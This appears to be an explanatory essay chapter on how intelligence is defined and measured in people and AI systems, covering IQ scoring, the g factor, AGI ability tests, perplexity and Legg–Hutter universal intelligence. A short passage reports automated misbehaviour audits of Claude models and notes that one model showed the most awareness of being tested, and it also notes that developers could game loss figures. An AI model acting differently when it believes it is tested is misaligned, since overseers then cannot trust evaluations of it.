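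Models can explain a proof more clearly when asked. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra to state two key properties of one construction, and it pieced them together from claims scattered through the paper. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the whole proof and got one, according to Gasarch (2026) in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*.

Many of the proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks each step. Lean would also accept a proof found by blind search, so its acceptance is evidence that a proof is correct but only weak evidence of understanding. How the proof works is more informative. One result concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that at least five are needed. AI raised that minimum to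 six by proving that any colouring with five colours would imply the existence of a more regular kind, and that no colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the AI searched for a bigger network. Mathematicians had already studied similar regular colourings, but had not used them to settle the general case.

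If a mathematician had found that argument, we would say she understood the problem. On the ability account, the AI system deserves much the same credit, since it used known ideas in a new way and nobody could have given it the answer. We would also expect the mathematician to understand related problems, but we can't automatically expect this of the system because we know less about the limits of its abilities.

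The mathematician Bill Thurston held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis (2026) takes this line as his motto in *The fall of the theorem economy*. AI can now supply theorems without giving people much of either. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need about 200 days to get through the proof.

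Thurston's standard suggests that we can compare human and AI explanations by testing whether they help students solve problems they couldn't solve before. A good textbook would pass this test without understanding anything, so the explainer should also have to answer the students' questions, including ones that nobody has asked before.

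## Giving people and machines the same test

An obvious way to compare a person with an AI system is to give both the same test. In 1923, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test, which he offered as a starting point until research produced something better. By that definition, whichever scored higher would be more intelligent, but the comparison works only if a score means the same thing for both.

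### What an IQ of 130 means

An IQ isn't a count of correct answers. Publishers first give the test to a large sample of people and record the mean score μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. They then convert each later score x:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose adults average 40 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 10. An adult who gets 60 right has an IQ of 130, which about 2% of people reach. Test publishers use separate figures for each age group, so a ten-year-old who gets 60 right would have a higher IQ.

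Anyone can put a model's score into this formula, although it is unclear which age group a model belongs to. The result shows where the model would rank among people on that test. A person's intelligence score also predicts success at school, income and length of life, according to research that Gignac and Szodorai review. They want researchers to look for similar predictions for AI, but admit that it will be hard to decide what the scores should predict. Until researchers find such predictions, we can infer little from an IQ of 130 about what else a model can do. Chen complains that the media mislead the public by using IQ tests and college entrance exams to judge AI without considering such differences.

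A model's IQ score can also depend heavily on the scoring method. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) scored eight models with two standard methods, one based on the number of correct answers and the other also on which questions were answered correctly. The two methods usually agree closely for people, but they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash IQs of 121.4 and 80.7. The first method gave GPT-5 an IQ of 100 and GPT-4 Turbo 99.2, although GPT-4 Turbo gave valid answers to only 44.5% of the questions. These results make it hard to believe that the scores measure anything like human IQ.

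### The general factor

An IQ score combines results from very different tasks, such as defining words and mentally rotating shapes. This is reasonable for people because those who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Statisticians can summarise these correlations by finding the weighted total that captures as much of the variation in scores as possible. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the share it captures is:

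[1 + (K − 1) × r] ÷ K

If 12 tests correlate with each other at 0.45, a single factor accounts for about 50% of the variation in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 8%. In real human data, the general factor, known as *g*, accounts for roughly 40% to 50%.

Psychologists disagree about what causes *g*. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested the brain's processing speed. Godfrey Thomson pointed out that *g* doesn't need a single cause. If each test draws on many small abilities, any two tests will share some of them, and their scores will correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore separates "psychometric *g*", the statistical summary, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that might explain it. There is much stronger evidence for psychometric *g* than for psychological *g*.

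The summary also describes differences between people, so nobody can find *g* by studying one person. This makes "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) a confusing term. Most people use it for a machine with roughly human abilities in every area, while Gignac and Szodorai would use it for whatever AI systems' scores on different tests have in common. Researchers have found general factors in dogs and deer, so by their definition a collection of quite weak AI systems could show AGI.

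### A general factor in AI scores

AI systems also show a general factor, and it looks stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. Krakauer found one that accounted for 90% in 19 models on five tests.

The way the samples came about may have inflated these figures. If we gave the same tests to children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary would correlate strongly with arithmetic, and even with shoe size, because all three increase with age. Krakauer warns that models form a similar sequence, since developers design each one to improve on the last. The models also learned from overlapping text, and developers work to raise scores on well-known tests. Near-copies may also inflate the figures. Ilić and Gignac removed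 most of their initial 3,862 models for being too similar to others, though larger samples gave much the same results.

Krakauer partly controls for time by looking at shorter periods. On four tests, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. With so few models in the later group, the drop may be due to chance.

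Finding a general factor in both people and models wouldn't show that the two are the same factor. Expensive cars tend to be faster, quieter and more comfortable than cheap ones, so scores on car tests would probably have a general factor too. Ilić and Gignac suggest that models may share a common efficiency in processing information, but leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or just learned achievement.

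### Equal scores from different abilities

Suppose people and AI models take a 30-question test meant to measure reasoning. The people have never seen questions like these, but the models were trained on 15 of the test's questions and have memorized the answers.

| | Answers recalled | Unfamiliar questions solved | Score | Score on 30 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 70% of 30 = 21 | 21 | 21 |
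| Models | 15 | 40% of 15 = 6 | 21 | 12 |

Both groups score 21, but the people reason much better. The test lacks *measurement invariance*, which requires that test-takers with equal ability have the same expected score regardless of group. Let r be the share of unfamiliar questions that a test-taker can solve. The expected score is 30r for a person and 15 + 15r for a model, so if both have r = 0.6, the person's expected score is 18 and the model's is 24.

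Each of these formulas has a starting value (0 or 15) and a slope (30 or 15). Researchers can compare the two groups' averages fairly only if both groups have the same starting value and slope. Chen similarly requires words to mean the same for people and machines.

Nobody can observe r directly in a real test, so psychologists check whether particular questions are equally hard for members of the two groups who have the same overall ability. For AI, they would first have to decide which systems make up the group, and the result might depend on whether they chose hundreds of small models or a few leading ones.

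Practice can spoil a comparison between people too. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practised repeating lists of digits for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, when a typical adult manages about seven. This doesn't mean their memories were ten times better than other people's. In another study, training people on digits didn't improve their memory for letters.

### One definition or two

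Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. They require the goal to be novel to try to exclude the effects of practice. Their definitions for people and machines differ only in the mechanism, which is perceptual and cognitive processes for people and computational algorithms for machines.

If those last words only state where the capacity comes from, the two definitions are the same. A runner's speed comes from legs and a car's from an engine, but one definition of speed covers both. The words also can't mark a strict boundary, because an exact computer simulation of a brain would seem to use both kinds of process.

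"Maximal" is harder to apply to both. For a person, it means the best they can do when they try, which can be well above their usual performance. For an AI system, the best result depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare counting such gains as intelligence to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its parts and the parts may not be separable. People should then have the same instructions and tools. If they do, the paired definitions can work as one, though each result applies to a particular setup.

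### Intelligence, achievement and expertise

Gignac and Szodorai define achievement as what someone has learned in a particular field through teaching or practice, such as the knowledge of law needed to pass a bar exam. They define expertise as an exceptionally high level of skill after long practice. In their view, people show intelligence when they solve problems they haven't learned how to solve. In 2024 they concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of intelligence.

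There were good reasons at the time not to compare machines' scores on a reasoning test directly with people's. Researchers were training systems on puzzles like the ones in the test, and even people who merely retake a well-known reasoning test improve by about two questions each time without reasoning any better. Programmers also supplied strategies that human test-takers have to devise themselves. One system could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, but its programmers had given it procedures for organising the problem.

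Leading systems in 2026 have answered much of this criticism, partly by mastering the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. AI systems have also proved theorems that no one had proved before, so they can't have memorised the proofs.

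Gignac and Szodorai ideally want test-takers not to know even the type of question to expect, and models have practised on enormous numbers of puzzles and proofs. But mathematicians also practise for years, and a new proof still counts as evidence of their intelligence. Applying a stricter rule to machines would mean abandoning the shared definition. The 2024 verdict is therefore out of date for the best systems, though it still applies to any high score that comes from training on similar questions.

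AGI Society warns against combining the successes of different systems. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only formalised and checked it. Crediting Astra with the solution would be like crediting a person with a colleague's discovery.

### A human ability test for AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test for it with tasks adapted from human ability tests. The categories come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups abilities according to how people's scores on many tests correlate. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points:

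| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. A current model would almost certainly score higher. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback. The best agents now do this very well in the ARC-AGI-3 games. On Epoch AI's combined scale for AI models, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but scores on that scale can't be converted into a percentage of human ability.

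AI abilities remain uneven. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He finds that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or false statements, which makes them harder to describe.

One strength of the ten-ability test is that psychologists had settled the categories beforehand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a developer therefore can't choose the abilities its model happens to be good at. It also criticises the definition for not specifying whether an ability counts if a model shows it only when prompted.

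The total is less useful than the separate scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information could be generally intelligent, however many points it earned elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten results.

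The zero for memory storage also depends on what counts as part of the system. An agent with an external store can often answer a question about yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searches of external records as "contortions" that hide a missing ability. They have a practical reason, since these methods are expensive and work badly when a task takes weeks. But if a future agent could use its records as flexibly as a person uses memory, it would have to get credit for memory under a functional definition.

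The percentages also lack a human comparison. A score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, so many well-educated adults might fall short. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving their own test of ten abilities to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each ability, they would report the percentage of those people an AI system beats. They judge what a system accomplishes, whatever method it uses. So far they have published only invented profiles to illustrate the idea.

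### Performance and competence

A test-taker can score poorly despite having the ability being tested. Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone can do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. For example, a tired driver may take a wrong turn on a route she knows well.

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons of people and machines often ignore this distinction. For example, researchers can create images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a vision system confidently identifies as, say, a guitar. Part of this apparent difference in how people and the system see comes from the test, because the system has to choose from a list of labels, whereas a person can say that the picture looks like nothing. People did much better than chance when Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked them to guess which label the system had chosen.

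Firestone suggests imposing a machine's limits on people, or human limits on a machine. Sometimes it may be fairer to use different tasks for each. The concept of measurement invariance supports using different tasks, because identical questions don't guarantee that the scores mean the same thing.

In 2024 the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described a human-centred bias in judging language models, which is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test designed for people. For example, researchers had found that models were worse than people at handling sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had been trained for the task. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen gave larger models a short prompt with examples, and they did better than the people had.

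The other bias is to dismiss a model's success because it used a method that people don't use. The small network that does clock arithmetic by adding angles uses such a method, but the method works for pairs of numbers the network never saw in training. That is a good reason to say the network can do the arithmetic.

Even so, models shouldn't always get the benefit of the doubt. Someone could excuse any failure by claiming that a better prompt would have helped, so anyone who claims this needs to find such a prompt and show that it doesn't give away the answer. An unusual method should also work on new problems. Clever Hans's method of watching people failed when his questioner didn't know the answer.

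### Crane's objection to a single scale

Even better tests may not produce a single ranking. In Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People can think or act intelligently or unintelligently, and what counts as intelligent depends on the context. Someone who is poor at mathematics may be very good at understanding other people. Crane considers it a narrow stipulation to call performance on IQ tests "intelligence". He rejects a single scale with a bacterium at the bottom and a brilliant philosopher at the top.

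A word can be evaluative and still describe something we can measure. "Healthy" is evaluative, and doctors measure blood pressure. Crane's objection to a single scale is stronger, because combining different abilities means deciding how much each one matters. A person who scored 60% on each of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test would beat GPT-5, which scored 57% overall. Dropping memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, would reverse the ranking without any change in either one's abilities. She would still have 60%, but GPT-5 would have 57 of the remaining 90 points, or 63%.

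Some comparisons don't depend on how much each ability counts. Burnell and colleagues imagine a system that outperforms 99% of people on each of ten abilities. At most 1% of people would match or beat it on any given ability, so at most 10% would do so on at least one. The remaining people, at least 90%, would score lower on all ten, and the system would rank above them under any weighting.

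## Intelligence as the ability to predict

Scoring prediction seems to avoid having to decide how much each ability counts. A person and a language model can read the same text, say how likely each possible next word is, and get a score in the same unit. Predicting text also draws on many abilities. Someone predicting what follows "17 × 23 =" does better by multiplying, and someone predicting the end of a detective story does better by working out who did it.

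### Perplexity

The score depends on p, the probability that the predictor gave to the word that actually came next. That word costs −log₂ p bits. Suppose the probabilities for three words were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The words cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this average:

perplexity = 2² = 4

A perplexity of 4 means that the predictor did as well as someone choosing each time among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Overconfidence raises perplexity sharply. If a word occurs that the predictor gave a 1% probability, it adds 6.6 bits to the total loss, and if the predictor gave it zero probability, the perplexity becomes infinite.

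A program can also use a predictor to compress a text. The compressed size is about the sum of the bits for each word, so a better predictor is a better compressor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people predict text in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He reasoned that anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without being able to state them. For each character in a passage, his subject guessed among the 26 letters and the space until she was right. In one passage of 102 characters, her first guess was right 79 times and her second 8 times. Only 8 characters took more than five guesses.

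Shannon counted how many guesses the subject needed for each character and did not ask for probabilities. He imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could reconstruct the passage from the guess counts alone, so the counts contain the same information as the text. Shannon used how often each count occurred to calculate upper and lower limits on the average number of bits needed per character. With about 100 earlier characters visible, the limits were 1.3 and 0.6 bits, compared with about 4.75 bits if all 27 characters were equally likely.

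An English word with its space averages about 5.5 characters, so these limits correspond to a perplexity per word of about 10 to 140. Shannon could accept such a wide range because he was measuring English, but it is too imprecise for ranking a person against a machine.

### People against language models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared humans and language models on passages from web pages. In one experiment, 60 people repeatedly guessed the most likely next token and then saw the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 got 56%, and GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many weights, scored higher than every person. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

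Many tokens are fragments of words, which people aren't used to predicting. Counting only whole words shrank the gap considerably. That may be because people find fragments awkward to predict, or because leaving them out also removed many rare names that models know.

Perplexity, unlike accuracy, depends on the probabilities the predictor gives to all possible tokens. A model produces these automatically, but a person can't state probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, and asking only about the right token would reveal it. So in another experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people a passage and two candidates, the real next token and one generated by the language model GPT-2-small. Participants rated how likely one candidate was compared with the other by choosing one of 11 levels from 1% to 99%.

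Such comparisons can give a probability. Suppose only "mat", "rug" and "sofa" could come next, the right word is "mat", and a person thinks each of the others is half as likely. The three words' likelihoods relative to "mat" add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, so the person gives "mat" a probability of 1/2. For a full vocabulary, the researchers estimated this sum from a few plausible alternatives.

By this method, people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2-small. The exact human figure means little, because the calculation assumed that everyone had the same probabilities in mind, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues think people did badly partly because they are poor at expressing their expectations as accurate probabilities. Unlike a model's score, a person's score also depends on this skill. However, people also lost the simpler guessing game, which required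 no probabilities.

### What follows if small models win

GPT-2-small, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicted web text better than the people it was compared with, but it could rarely keep a page of text coherent, which they could easily do. Defining intelligence as the ability to predict web text would make the model more intelligent than those people. Almost nobody would accept that, so the definition fails Carnap's test of similarity to the ordinary concept.

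Unlike a writer, who needs only one good continuation, a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may also have predicted better than people because they store more general knowledge. A good next-token predictor could still be poor at planning.

Averaging a predictor's loss over all tokens can hide the benefit of reasoning. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token report depends on a difficult deduction, and making that deduction reduces the loss on the token by 10 bits. The average loss falls by only 0.01 bits per token, which is less than a predictor could gain by learning the author's favourite phrases.

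Someone who still thinks intelligence is prediction could have people and models forecast something else, such as which experiments will succeed, and score both with the same formula. Stating one probability of success is much easier than stating 50,000 probabilities. But someone would have to choose the experiments, and a set with more chemistry than psychology would favour whoever knew more chemistry. The person choosing the questions would still be deciding how much each ability counts, even though the score would be a single number.

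### The 2026 argument about perplexity

AI developers track the same quantity during pretraining, usually as an average called *loss* or log-perplexity. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures. He proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and on safeguards required before each increase.

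*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased model reached 0.732. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.7.

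These figures don't show where people are on the scale. If the 2022 result carries over, models had passed people before GPT-3.5, the first model on OpenAI's curve. Perplexity can therefore show how much models have improved on earlier ones, but limiting how far they exceed people requires another test. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman also suggest that the limits could loosen as human abilities grow. A model's perplexity wouldn't measure that growth.

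Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He also published Anthropic's losses, which fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

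Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its models predict better, because each company uses its own data and units. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic also divides text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models each need 12 bits in total to encode a sentence. A model that splits it into four tokens uses 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 8, while one that splits it into six uses 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and both companies could test on the same text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could supply that text fairly easily.

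One of Kaplan's objections bears directly on whether prediction is intelligence. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
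| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, because later training by reward had made o3 much more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do but not the most. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show a similar pattern. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among those that reason before answering, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier.

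These results are evidence against equating intelligence with predicting text, but they leave open whether it could be another kind of prediction. A model trained to write working programs through reinforcement learning may be better at predicting what a program will do. Its pretraining loss can't reflect that improvement because developers measure the loss before reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could make it look worse without losing much business, for example by changing the end of pretraining. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. So a poor score doesn't prove that a model lacks ability.

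Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss could push developers towards smaller pretrained models and more training by reward, which he thinks may be less safe. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. He would combine loss with measures taken after all training, including a capability index.

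### Surprise in living things

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, set out in a 2010 review, applies the same quantity to organisms. It says that an organism has a model of what causes its sensations. The *surprise* of a sensation is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of that sensation under the model, just as a predictor's loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability it gave that word. Living things survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so they have to keep their average surprise low. For a fish, for example, being out of water is a state of very high surprise.

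An organism can't usually calculate surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of a sensation. Friston proposes that it minimises a quantity that is easier to work with and never smaller than surprise:

free energy = surprise + error in beliefs about the cause

The error is zero when the beliefs match what the model implies given the sensation. Suppose a woman hears a thump upstairs. Her model gave the thump a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits. The cause could be the cat or the wind, and her model implies that the cat is three times as likely as the wind. If she considers them equally likely, the free energy is about 2.2 bits. If she corrects her beliefs to 3/4 for the cat and 1/4 for the wind, it falls to 2 bits. Friston describes perception as this kind of correction. She can also act to reduce future surprise, perhaps by keeping the cat downstairs.

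A model in pretraining can reduce its prediction errors only by predicting better, because it can't change the text. An organism can also make its surroundings easier to predict, and a limpet on a rock may well be surprised less often than a physicist, so low surprise is poor evidence of intelligence.

### The dark room

If organisms only minimised surprise, they could walk into a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, who discussed this objection with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark in 2012, replies that surprise depends on the organism's model. Evolution has given people a model in which they are usually warm and fed, so being cold and hungry in the dark would be very surprising. The model of an animal that lives in caves might predict a dark room.

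This reply works mathematically, but it uses "expect" in an unusual sense. A prisoner who has gone without dinner for a week may correctly predict that she won't get any tonight. Going hungry still surprises her in Friston's sense, because the probability in her model represents what suits her rather than what she thinks will happen.

A probability of that kind can represent a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Suppose being fed has a utility of 2 and being hungry a utility of 0. If each probability is proportional to 2 to the power of the utility, being fed has a probability of 4/5 and being hungry 1/5. The surprise is then about 0.3 bits for being fed and 2.3 bits for being hungry, the same difference of 2 as between the utilities. Avoiding surprise therefore leads to the same choice as seeking utility. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2018 that the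 dark room remains a serious problem for purely predictive accounts of motivation.

Another reply is that agents are curious. In later versions of Friston's theory, agents also value actions that reduce their uncertainty, so someone in an unfamiliar dark room would look for the light switch. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an artificial agent should be rewarded for improving its predictions. Such an agent would soon have nothing left to learn in an empty room, and it could not get better at predicting the random flicker on an untuned television. Curiosity explains why an agent would leave the room, but an agent with no other motive might starve while working on an interesting puzzle.

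### Benefiting from predictions

Chen considers prediction a promising definition because it explains a lot and researchers can test it, but he thinks it doesn't adequately connect predictions with behaviour. His *extended predictive hypothesis* therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. He calls the second ability *gainability*. He also divides prediction into spontaneous and reactive kinds, and uses the framework to explain creativity, learning and planning.

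An agent can predict well but use its predictions badly. Suppose two gamblers both know that a coin lands heads three-quarters of the time, and a bookmaker pays even money. One stakes everything on heads at every toss and is ruined the first time the coin lands tails. The other stakes half her money on heads each time, and in the long run her money grows by about 14% per toss.

In games like this, researchers could measure gainability separately from prediction, as how close an agent's winnings come to what its predictions would have allowed. Shannon's colleague John Kelly worked out the relationship between prediction and winnings in 1956. If two gamblers divide all their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign, and one has an average log loss that is one bit lower, her money doubles relative to the other's with each bet, on average. In 1978, Thomas Cover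 and Roger King used this relationship to measure how well people predict text. They had people bet on the next letter and estimated a log loss of about 1.3 bits per letter.

The rules of a betting game define the benefit as money, but in ordinary life someone has to decide what counts as a benefit. If two people forecast rain and only one takes an umbrella, the other may have failed to use her forecast, or she may enjoy getting wet. Judging how well she benefited requires knowing her preferences, so Chen's definition reintroduces utility.

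It is even harder to say what would benefit an AI agent. Chen could treat "benefit" as performance at a set task, as he did with "adaptation", and the word would then mean the same for a person and a machine. But it would measure how well each achieved a goal that an examiner had chosen, whether or not achieving it benefited them.

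## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

An examiner who has to choose the goals can choose as many as possible. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as a weighted total of an agent's success in every situation that a computer could simulate. They wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and started from what psychologists had said about human intelligence.

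### From psychologists' definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence. W. F. Dearborn called it "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", W. V. Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life. All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Words such as "profit" and "success" imply a goal, though the psychologists mostly don't specify it. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual can't know in advance everything it will face. Legg and Hutter combined these features into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

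It is unsurprising that those ten definitions agree, because Legg and Hutter picked them for their similar outlook. Other definitions fitted less well. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", for example, leaves abstract thinking undefined. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, which the 52 professors listed. An agent could get the same effect from abilities that people don't have.

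This makes it easier to compare people and machines, because nobody has to decide first whether a machine "reasons". In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasted their definition with those of psychologists, which he dismissed as "black boxes containing human parts".

### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrate their approach with a game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best strategy is to guess 1 every time. But if each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, two heads is the most likely result. A sensible player who doesn't know whether the coins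 are fair will keep track of the results and change her guess if necessary.

The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. In each round the agent takes an action (the guess), then receives an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward ($0 or $1). Legg and Hutter use rewards to convey the goal because some agents don't understand language. A trainer can't explain a goal to a dog in words, for example, but can teach it a trick with treats. They admit that this mixes working out what the task is with being able to do it.

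### The formula term by term

The agent's *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action after every possible history of the game so far. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "guess whichever number has come up most often". A player following the second policy learns even though the policy never changes, because its guesses depend on the history. A language model with fixed weights fits this description closely. Legg and Hutter say that the agent could also be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". In practice, an examiner can restart the same model with an empty history but can't make a person forget a game they have already played.

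The *environment*, μ, gives the probability of each observation and reward after every possible history. For example, in the Two Coins Game with fair coins, a guess of 1 earns the reward with probability 1/2. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in environment μ. The total is capped at 1 because it isn't obvious how to weigh early rewards against later ones. For example, one agent might quickly find a way to get 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second only 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900.

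Legg and Hutter let each environment's rewards determine the time horizon, rather than fixing one for all environments. The Two Coins Game goes on forever, so its rewards would have to shrink to keep the total under the cap, such as 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. Guessing 1 every time with fair coins then has a value of 1/2. A player who takes five rounds to notice that the coins are biased can then win only 1/32 of the total. Another version could spread its rewards over more rounds, so that learning counts for more.

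K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (Chollet used the same idea to define priors and experience.) The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test and answers 10 is using this principle. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Both answers fit the first four numbers, but the test counts 10 as correct.

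The *universal intelligence* of an agent is the sum over all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

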